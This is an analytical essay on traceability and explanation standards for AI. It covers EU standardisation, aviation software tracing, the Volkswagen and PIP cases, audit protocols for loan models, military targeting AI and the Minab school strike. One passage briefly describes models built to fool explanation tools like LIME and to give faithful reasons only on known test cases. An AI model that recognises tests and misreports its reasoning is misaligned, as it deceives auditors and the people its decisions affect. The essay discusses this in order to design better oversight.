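The order is unfortunate for traceability, because a list of log entries is probably the easiest part of the field to standardise and the part where a standard would help a checker most. The vendor that logs only "application scored" and a time can currently defend its choice because no cited standard specifies more. If prEN 18229-1 ends up listing the input, model version, output, reasons and human action as log entries, the vendor would largely lose that defence. If it repeats that logs should suit the system's purpose, it will add very little to the law.

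### What aviation software traces

Commercial aircraft makers have worked with a much stricter production standard for decades. DO-178C, which the US body RTCA published in 2011, covers the software on board. The US Federal Aviation Administration accepts it as one way to show that software meets the rules, so it is formally optional, like a harmonised standard. For software whose failure could bring down an aircraft, it sets 71 objectives, and someone other than the author of the work has to verify 30 of them.

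The central idea of DO-178C is that developers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and trace every piece of code back to a requirement. If the bank wrote its loan software this way, the requirement "refuse if debts exceed 45 percent of income and the applicant has been in the job for less than two years" would trace to one line of code with two conditions. For the most critical software, DO-178C also requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself.

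| Test | Debts | Years in job | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 percent | 1 | Refuse |
| B | 40 percent | 1 | Accept |
| C | 50 percent | 3 | Accept |

Tests A and B differ only in debts, and tests A and C only in time in the job, so three tests are enough.

Suppose a programmer adds a condition that refuses anyone from Eastside. A reviewer who traces the code back finds no requirement for it. The tests also reveal it, because they were written from the requirements and none of them shows the new condition changing an outcome. The bank must then either delete the condition or write down a requirement to refuse people from Eastside, where colleagues and inspectors can read it. This is a good defence against hidden reasons, even when nobody suspects the programmer.

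However, this works only if the reasons for a decision are in the code. The code that runs a neural network is mostly a short loop that multiplies and adds. Processing a single application runs nearly every line, so test coverage looks excellent after one test. If the network has learned to penalise Eastside, the penalty is spread across thousands of weights, and nobody wrote any of them to meet a requirement. Tracing a weight back usually leads only to the training data and the training program.

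Some of the discipline still applies. The software around the model, which collects the application, calls the network, prints the reasons and writes the log, is ordinary code that a vendor could trace line by line. The vendor can also trace requirements to data and tests. The requirement "Neighbourhood must not affect the decision" can lead to a specification that excludes the field, a check for other fields that reveal it, and a test that changes only the neighbourhood in 10,000 past applications. The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, has proposed a similar approach called "learning assurance", which moves much of the checking to the data and the training process. But the vendor loses the guarantee that a reviewer will notice an unwanted rule nobody thought to test for.

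Tracing also can't fix a bad requirement. The flight-control function involved in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, behaved largely as its designers had specified. Similarly, if a system must give three reasons in every letter, its code can be flawless and its tests complete even though the reasons are false.

### Volkswagen recognised the test

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that cheated on emissions tests. The official test takes place on rollers in a laboratory and follows a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software recognised the test from signals such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure, and then turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had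 the software.

The models that Slack and colleagues disguised from LIME work the same way, so a standard that set a fixed test for explanations would encourage vendors to do the same. If a vendor knew which thousand applications were in the official test, it could give faithful reasons for those and convenient ones for the rest.

Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests is mainly an argument against performance standards, but it also shows a weakness in production standards. US rules already required carmakers applying for certification to disclose any software that reduces emission controls in normal driving, and Volkswagen left it out. A duty to document design choices works poorly against a company that has decided to lie, unless someone compares the documents with the product. In this case the evidence was in the engine software, where Contag and colleagues later found the code that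 recognised the test (*How They Did It*, 2017).

A test that Volkswagen had not prepared for exposed its cars. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University drove diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment and found far higher emissions than in the laboratory. The EU has since added road tests to its approval procedure. Since 2020, the Commission has also been able to have cars already on the market tested and to fine makers up to €30,000 per car.

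Rerunning real refusals tests loan software much as a road test tests a car. A production standard can require the records needed to do this, and it can give vendors notice that an inspector will choose part of the test afterwards. The standard can't by itself make the part fixed in advance trustworthy.

### PIP had a certificate

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel in its approved design. Hundreds of thousands of women received its implants. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality management system. It visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants tested. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

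One of the patients, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was using the wrong silicone. In 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or examine business records. They had to take all the necessary steps only when they had evidence that a product might not comply. But an assessor that never looks at purchase records is unlikely to find such evidence.

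The case raises doubts about EN 18286, which is also a quality management standard. PIP had procedures, documents and a certificate, and none of them described what was in the implants. A loan vendor could likewise keep an exemplary policy on training data while training its explanation branch on something else. Unlike PIP, the vendor would have no outside assessor, because it assesses itself. The CEN-CENELEC draft requires the documents to "be written for an audience of auditors", but for credit scoring the law does not guarantee that an auditor will read them before the software goes on sale.

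In response to PIP, the EU kept its system of certificates but changed the inspections. Its 2017 regulation on medical devices requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples of the product. Both ideas would transfer easily to software. During a surprise visit, inspectors could ask for the weights now in use, compare their hash with the one in the technical file, and rerun a few refusals. However, five years is a long interval between visits for a model that changes every quarter.

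### Who decides what the standard says

A standard on explanations has to settle some questions that are not technical, such as which group a letter should compare the applicant with and what share of readers must understand what to change.

In Europe, the committee that writes the standards, JTC 21, works largely out of public view. When Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies corporate lobbying, asked the European Commission for the affiliations of the committee's experts, the Commission replied that it held no documents showing them. The committee's internal platform shows Commission officials only which national standards body appointed each expert. The code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's identities or employers, and working documents don't normally leave the committee. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman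 that large technology companies dominated the work.

The Commission disputes this. It cites a survey by the committee in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The survey doesn't show who does the drafting or how many experts in each category have corporate clients. More reassuringly, an organisation that represents small businesses leads the group that wrote the quality management standard, and the consumer body ANEC has experts in every working group.

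The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, decided the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) explains that she found no maladministration because the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and reviews the substance of their work before approving it. But she encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more openness and made a series of suggestions. Her office announced the result two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), a heading that gives the criticism more prominence.

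The finding clears the Commission of breaching its duties, but it doesn't resolve the objection. The review comes after the committee has chosen among the alternatives, and outsiders who see only the final text can't tell which ones it rejected. The Commission points out that anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, and that member states and the European Parliament can formally object to a cited standard. These are real safeguards, although few refused applicants will read a draft standard.

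It may be better to divide the work between standards bodies and public authorities. BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) proposes that the EU should not use standards for matters such as defining ethical values or fundamental rights. Under that approach, JTC 21 could specify how to test whether readers understand a letter, including how to recruit them and how many to ask, while legislators or a supervisor set the pass mark. The division won't always be clean, since the choice of test question also favours some readers over others, but people who answer to voters would set the most obviously political number.

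### Standards arrive late

The European Commission first asked for the AI standards in 2023, and more than three years passed before it could cite one. In February 2026, the Commission said it was concerned about the delay and had urged CEN and CENELEC to act. Its review a year earlier had found problems in the drafts, including the level of detail in their technical requirements. By July, the EU had postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, partly because the standards were late.

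This shows that relying on standards has a drawback the argument for production rules leaves out. If companies can reasonably say they don't know how to comply, legislators come under pressure to wait, and applicants lose protection in the meantime. Standards can also become outdated quickly, as IEEE 7001's tests for user explanations did when fluent language models arrived.

As a fallback, the AI Act lets the Commission write its own technical rules, called "common specifications", which have a similar legal effect to standards. In February the Commission had no plans to do so, but it said it could issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It could finish a list of log entries for credit decisions much sooner than a general account of transparency, and there seems little reason to delay the list until the general account is ready.

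### When the paperwork replaces the thing

Even under a timely standard, a vendor can have complete documentation and a bad system. Documents are easier to audit than neural networks, so auditors tend to ask for more documents, and companies learn to supply them. Even without lying, an engineer who has to fill in a form about explanation quality before each release will soon learn which wording gets it approved.

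The best reply is to prefer evidence that the work itself produces over descriptions of it. A production protocol for the loan vendor could have these steps.

1. Before training, the vendor lodges with an outside body a hash of its specification, including the permitted inputs and the rule for choosing reasons.
2. For every training run, it lodges hashes of the data, the settings and the resulting weights.
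3. When it picks a model for release, it lists all the runs with their accuracy and explains its choice.
4. An inspector chooses one run at random for the vendor to repeat, and chooses the test applications only after the vendor has lodged the final weights.
5. The bank's software records the hash of the weights with each refusal.
6. The authority draws refusals from the bank's log and reruns them.

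The second step would catch the vendor that trained an explanation branch on old refusal letters, because the hash commits the vendor to a dataset that an inspector can demand to see. The third makes it harder to train twenty networks and release the one with the least awkward explanations without disclosing the others. Rounding may prevent the repeated run in the fourth step from matching the original exactly, so the protocol needs a tolerance.

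A dishonest vendor could still train nineteen networks on another machine and list only the twentieth. An inspector could check for this by reading the vendor's invoices, as the patient in the PIP case thought TÜV Rheinland should have done. If the vendor had paid for twenty runs' worth of computing but listed only one, the inspector could ask it to explain the difference. This would work well for a large language model, which is very expensive to train, but a loan-scoring network may train on a laptop in an afternoon, and no invoice would show it.

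The protocol can show which model refused the applicant and whether the stated reasons hold when someone reruns the application, but not whether the applicant understood those reasons.

### Auditors by the end of the year

The United States has no equivalent of the EU's harmonised standards for AI, but it is trying a production-side approach with the largest developers. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX met officials to set dates for carrying out an accord with the Trump administration. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reports the main deadlines. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce a process for internal controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies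 aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

The accord is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which quotes the news site Semafor. A company that misses a deadline therefore breaks a public promise to the government, but the accord itself does not make this illegal. The deadline for auditors falls a month before the one for minimum standards, so auditors may begin work without agreed standards to apply. A company that chooses its auditor and then helps write the standards also has some influence over both.

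The controls the White House described concern the alignment of models and whether they gain access to computer systems "in unexpected ways". They do not cover giving reasons to the people a model affects. But an auditor who checks such controls will need logs that link an action to a model version and the people who approved it, and the refused applicant needs much the same records from the bank.

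## Military systems and checks between states

Usually nobody can compel an air force to explain why its software marked a building as a target, whereas a judge can order a bank to produce its log. National courts often accept a government's claim that disclosure would endanger security, and international courts depend largely on the consent of the states they judge. The party that most wants an explanation may be the enemy, and the air force has good reason not to give the enemy one.

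Military software can change faster than anyone can inspect it. A drone that waits for a person to approve each attack may need only a different setting to attack without approval, and its owner can install new software an hour after the inspectors leave. A bank could also change its software after an inspection, but its supervisor can come back and rerun the applications it refused last year, while a rival state has no right to return and check unless a treaty grants it.

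### What NATO and the Pentagon promise

NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021. Under the "Explainability and Traceability" principle, NATO and its members commit to applications that are "appropriately understandable and transparent", with verification by the alliance, by individual countries or by both. The principle does not specify who must understand the system or what records to keep, and members can largely decide for themselves what "appropriately" means. Despite its name, it does not expressly require that individual outputs be traceable.

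In 2022 the allies set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to help put the principles into practice. Its first task was to develop a certification standard that companies and armed forces could use to check new projects. The board also gives members a place to compare methods. It does not inspect systems, and it can't order an ally to open up a system or stop using one.

The US Department of Defense adopted its own principles in 2020. Its "traceable" principle requires that relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology and that its methods, data sources and design documents be auditable. This is more specific than NATO's wording, but it mainly concerns how engineers build a system and how it works in general. A force could keep complete design documents and still have no record of what the software displayed about a particular building on a given morning.

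US policy has since shifted towards speed. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office to cut its staff by about half. In January 2026 he promised an "AI-first" strategy, as O'Connor (2026) recalls in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. The strategy memo called moving too slowly a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", and told officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts. The traceability principle depends on people with the time and authority to audit systems. The Pentagon now has fewer independent testers and more pressure to deploy, although neither order was aimed at the principle.

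### A force checking its own supplier

The military buying a system has better access to it than anyone else who might check it, because the buyer can refuse to pay. A contract can require source code, a copy of the model for testing, logs in a documented format and the right to rerun any recommendation. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that help prevent such harm, "so they don't get them", and the same is probably true of logs.

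The contract must also specify who keeps which records, because a targeting system can have several makers. The Maven Smart System, the main US platform for combining intelligence and selecting targets, comes from the software company Palantir. Anthropic's Claude is one part of it, according to Defense One (2026). To trace a recommendation, an investigator might need the language model's version and output, Palantir's log, the original satellite image, and the name of the officer who approved the strike. If each organisation keeps only its own records, without a shared identifier, the investigator may be unable to connect them.

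Legal review gives armed forces a second chance to check a weapon before using it. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to determine whether using a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own rules. A reviewer could refuse to approve a missile until its maker shows how often it mistakes a bus for a rocket launcher and under what conditions.

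States seldom publish these reviews, so outsiders can't tell how demanding they are. A software update may also require a new review. Lawyers disagree about whether a program that only recommends targets counts as a weapon or a "means or method of warfare". If it doesn't, states could skip the review for the system whose reasons a commander most needs to question.

### Allies checking each other

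Allies have a practical reason to check each other's systems because they fight together. For example, if a Dutch artillery unit receives a target from an American system, the Dutch commander is responsible for the decision to fire but may not be allowed to see the American model.

A shared standard could require every such message to include the source and date of its intelligence, the software version and the name of the person who approved it. The Dutch unit could refuse to act on a message with an empty field, which would partly enforce the norm without a court. Allies could also agree on test methods, each run the tests on their own secret images, and exchange the results.

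A certificate from an ally requires much less disclosure than handing over a model, though even that may be difficult. *Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025) distinguishes internal transparency, meaning what a military's own people can know about a system, from external transparency, meaning what others can know. Militaries accept the internal kind more readily. It is unclear how much they will share even with allies, and states worry about how much detail to reveal about their testing. The partner with the most advanced system has the most reason to withhold information. States may therefore have to take an ally's certificate partly on trust.

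### Rivals checking each other

Rival states have tried to check each other's weapons for decades, and often succeeded when they could measure something physical. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors distinguished them by measuring neutrons from their warheads, without dismantling the missiles. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe this case in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* and argue that AI has no equivalent yet. Methods for interpreting a network's internals don't produce evidence that experts on both sides would accept.

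*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, by Lamberth and Scharre, describes several ways to verify limits on military AI. These methods mostly concern what a weapon can do, and they look weaker when applied to explanations and records.

| Option | What it could verify about a weapon | What it could verify about explanations and records |
|---|---|---|
| Limit size, range or payload | Whether a state has a banned type of drone | Nothing, since a drone's wingspan doesn't show whether it keeps a log |
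| Regulate visible behaviour | How a robot ship acts near other ships | Very little, since a ship can behave well without recording why |
| Restrict AI chips | Who can train the largest models | Nothing |
| Inspect the software | What is installed that day | Whether a logging or explanation component is present |
| Monitor it continuously | Whether the software has changed | Whether the component is still there |
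| Build functions into hardware | Limits that an update can't remove | Whether a recorder would survive an update |

Only the last three help, and all require a rival to get close to the system. Suppose a state has 200 drones and has secretly changed the software on 20 of them. Inspectors who check the software's hash on 20 randomly chosen drones have about an 89 percent chance of finding at least one altered drone. But the state could update all 200 that evening, after the inspectors leave. Lamberth and Scharre call inspections a weak option until someone solves this problem. Continuous monitoring might solve it, but an innocent update on the eve of a conflict could then set off an alarm and convince the other side that its rival was cheating.

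Secrecy need not rule out every inspection. Sweijs and Romansky cite a joint British and Norwegian exercise in dismantling a mock nuclear weapon. As part of that cooperation, the two countries developed a measuring device that showed inspectors whether an object passed but hid the measurements. Zero-knowledge proofs could do something similar for software, such as proving that a committed program always writes a log before it releases a weapon. Proving that a drone is running that program is harder, and would probably require trusted hardware that both sides had examined.

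The incentive to comply is weak too. Reciprocity does much to sustain arms control agreements, because each side fears that the other will copy its violations. But if one state stops recording why its systems chose their targets, its rival gains little by destroying its own records in return. The rival may care about the strikes themselves, but it has less reason to bargain over how well the other side can explain them.

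### The glass box

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a "glass box", a way to examine an attack afterwards without revealing every attack to a rival. They designed it for a treaty that would require human control of weapons.

1. During an attack, a tamper-resistant recorder stores what the operator saw, video of the operator at the controls and the commands the operator gave.
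2. The recorder stamps the record with the time and computes its hash.
3. The state gives the hash to a treaty body but keeps the record secret.
4. If someone later questions the attack, the state shows inspectors the record, and they check that it matches the hash.

A bank's log works on the same principle, but missing records of attacks are easier to detect than missing records of loan refusals, because other people usually know when an attack happens. If a missile hits a building at 10:45 and the treaty body has no hash for that time, the gap is suspicious. The rival state can therefore help check whether the log is complete. The hashes might reveal how many attacks a state was preparing, so the state could lodge one hash for a whole day's records.

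The record would show whether a person ordered the attack, which is the question Gubrud and Altmann wanted to answer, but not whether the person had thought about it. Video of an operator approving a target after four seconds, for example, is poor evidence that the operator exercised judgment. The box would contain the software's reasons only if the software had displayed some. If the state refused to open the record, the treaty body could report the refusal but probably couldn't do much more.

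### How much should a force have to explain?

There are reasonable arguments for keeping these norms narrow. The law of war permits camouflage, decoys and false information, though not tricks such as pretending to surrender, and a decoy would be useless if it had to be disclosed to the enemy. If an enemy learns that a system recognises rocket launchers by their heat and the spacing of their wheels, it can hide its launchers and build cheap copies. Marijan also warns that openness about how a system works could show attackers how to corrupt its data.

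These are good reasons to keep explanations from the enemy, but much weaker reasons to keep them from one's own commander, who has to take feasible precautions to verify that a target is military. A commander who sees only "military compound, 94 percent" can't do this, because the output doesn't show whether the software relied on an image from yesterday or from ten years ago.

A commander would find a short account of the system's output far more useful than the model's weights. The account would state what the system has identified the object as, which evidence supports that, how old the evidence is and what might contradict it. Much of this is traceability rather than explainability, and ordinary software can supply it even when nobody understands the network. The level of detail should depend on the time available. A planner choosing a building days in advance can read the sources, but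 a ship's crew with 20 seconds to stop a missile can't. The crew needs the explanation beforehand, through training and clear limits on when to use the system, and investigators need a full record afterwards.

Military secrecy is a sensible reason to limit who receives an explanation and when. A general exemption would go too far, because it would also withhold explanations from the people who have to decide whether an attack is lawful.

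### The school in Minab

An Associated Press investigation, summarised in Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, found that at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran. There is no final death toll. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians died, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 168 dead. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base and was inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to Amnesty International's study of satellite images, reported by Air Force Times.

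The strike is a hard test for traceability because the US certainly used AI in the campaign, but AI's role in this attack is uncertain. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. With its help, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That averages about one every 86 seconds, but reviewers may have had longer to check the school, because a July letter from the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) describes target lists drawn up before the attack.

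Reporting on a preliminary Pentagon inquiry pointed to outdated targeting data. A US official and another person familiar with the targeting told the Washington Post, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that the US military appeared to have carried out the strike. UN-appointed experts later concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and found reasonable grounds to believe the attack was a war crime. The US government rejected their report. The finding about the point of impact is compatible with outdated intelligence, because someone could have aimed at the school in the mistaken belief that it was a military building.

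Accounts of AI's role conflict, partly because they answer different questions.

- **Did AI select the school?** Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times report, states that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. Officials thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Even if that is right, it doesn't establish that the school was one of them.
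- **Did people ignore a warning?** Three sources told CNN that officials ignored repeated alerts to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", although the alerts were built into the targeting platform. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the sources believed this contributed directly to the strike.
- **Did a warning fail to reach them?** The Decoder, summarising the Los Angeles Times, describes an analyst's note about changes at the site that others missed because the military's systems didn't communicate. Kaine's letter cites reports that an analyst had raised doubts as early as 2019.
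- **Did people trust AI too much?** O'Connor writes that several media reports citing US officials blamed over-reliance on AI, along with old intelligence and ignored warnings. Former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans instead, according to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

Several of these accounts could be true together. For example, software can accurately display a wrong entry from an old database, and a person can fail to question it. But nothing published so far establishes whether AI contributed to this strike.

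The companies haven't settled the question either. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, published that month. If his account is accurate, Anthropic's leadership could not trace its own model's part in the most closely examined strike of the war. Amnesty International USA quotes Amodei's argument that the strike would not have crossed the company's red lines in any case, because "a human made that final call, not Claude". That may be a fair reading of the company's rules, but it doesn't address traceability, because a person can make the final call on the basis of false information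 from a machine.

The US government holds any relevant records that exist. A useful trace would show when the school entered the target list and from which database, whether Maven or Claude processed the entry, what warnings appeared, who saw them and who approved the strike. A glass box that covered only the final minutes could show whether an alert was on the screen, but it might miss most of the rest because the reported errors began years earlier.

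The US Navy published much of this kind of evidence in 1988, after the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Its report, released within seven weeks, used the ship's computer tapes, which showed the airliner climbing while crew members had reported it descending. Outsiders could compare what the system had shown with what the crew had believed, although the records didn't excuse anyone.

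An official cited by KEYT said that independent findings on the Minab school strike reached US Central Command in April, and attributed the delay in releasing them to a need to look further into failures that went back years. Lawmakers publicly demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon still hadn't released them by 26 November.

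Congress, unlike a rival state or a bereaved family, can use the Pentagon's budget to press for disclosure. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version of the annual defence bill that would restrict Hegseth's travel funds until he releases the investigation. That version is not law, and even if Congress passes it, the investigation may not include the software logs. Legislators would then have to request the logs separately to find out what Maven displayed.
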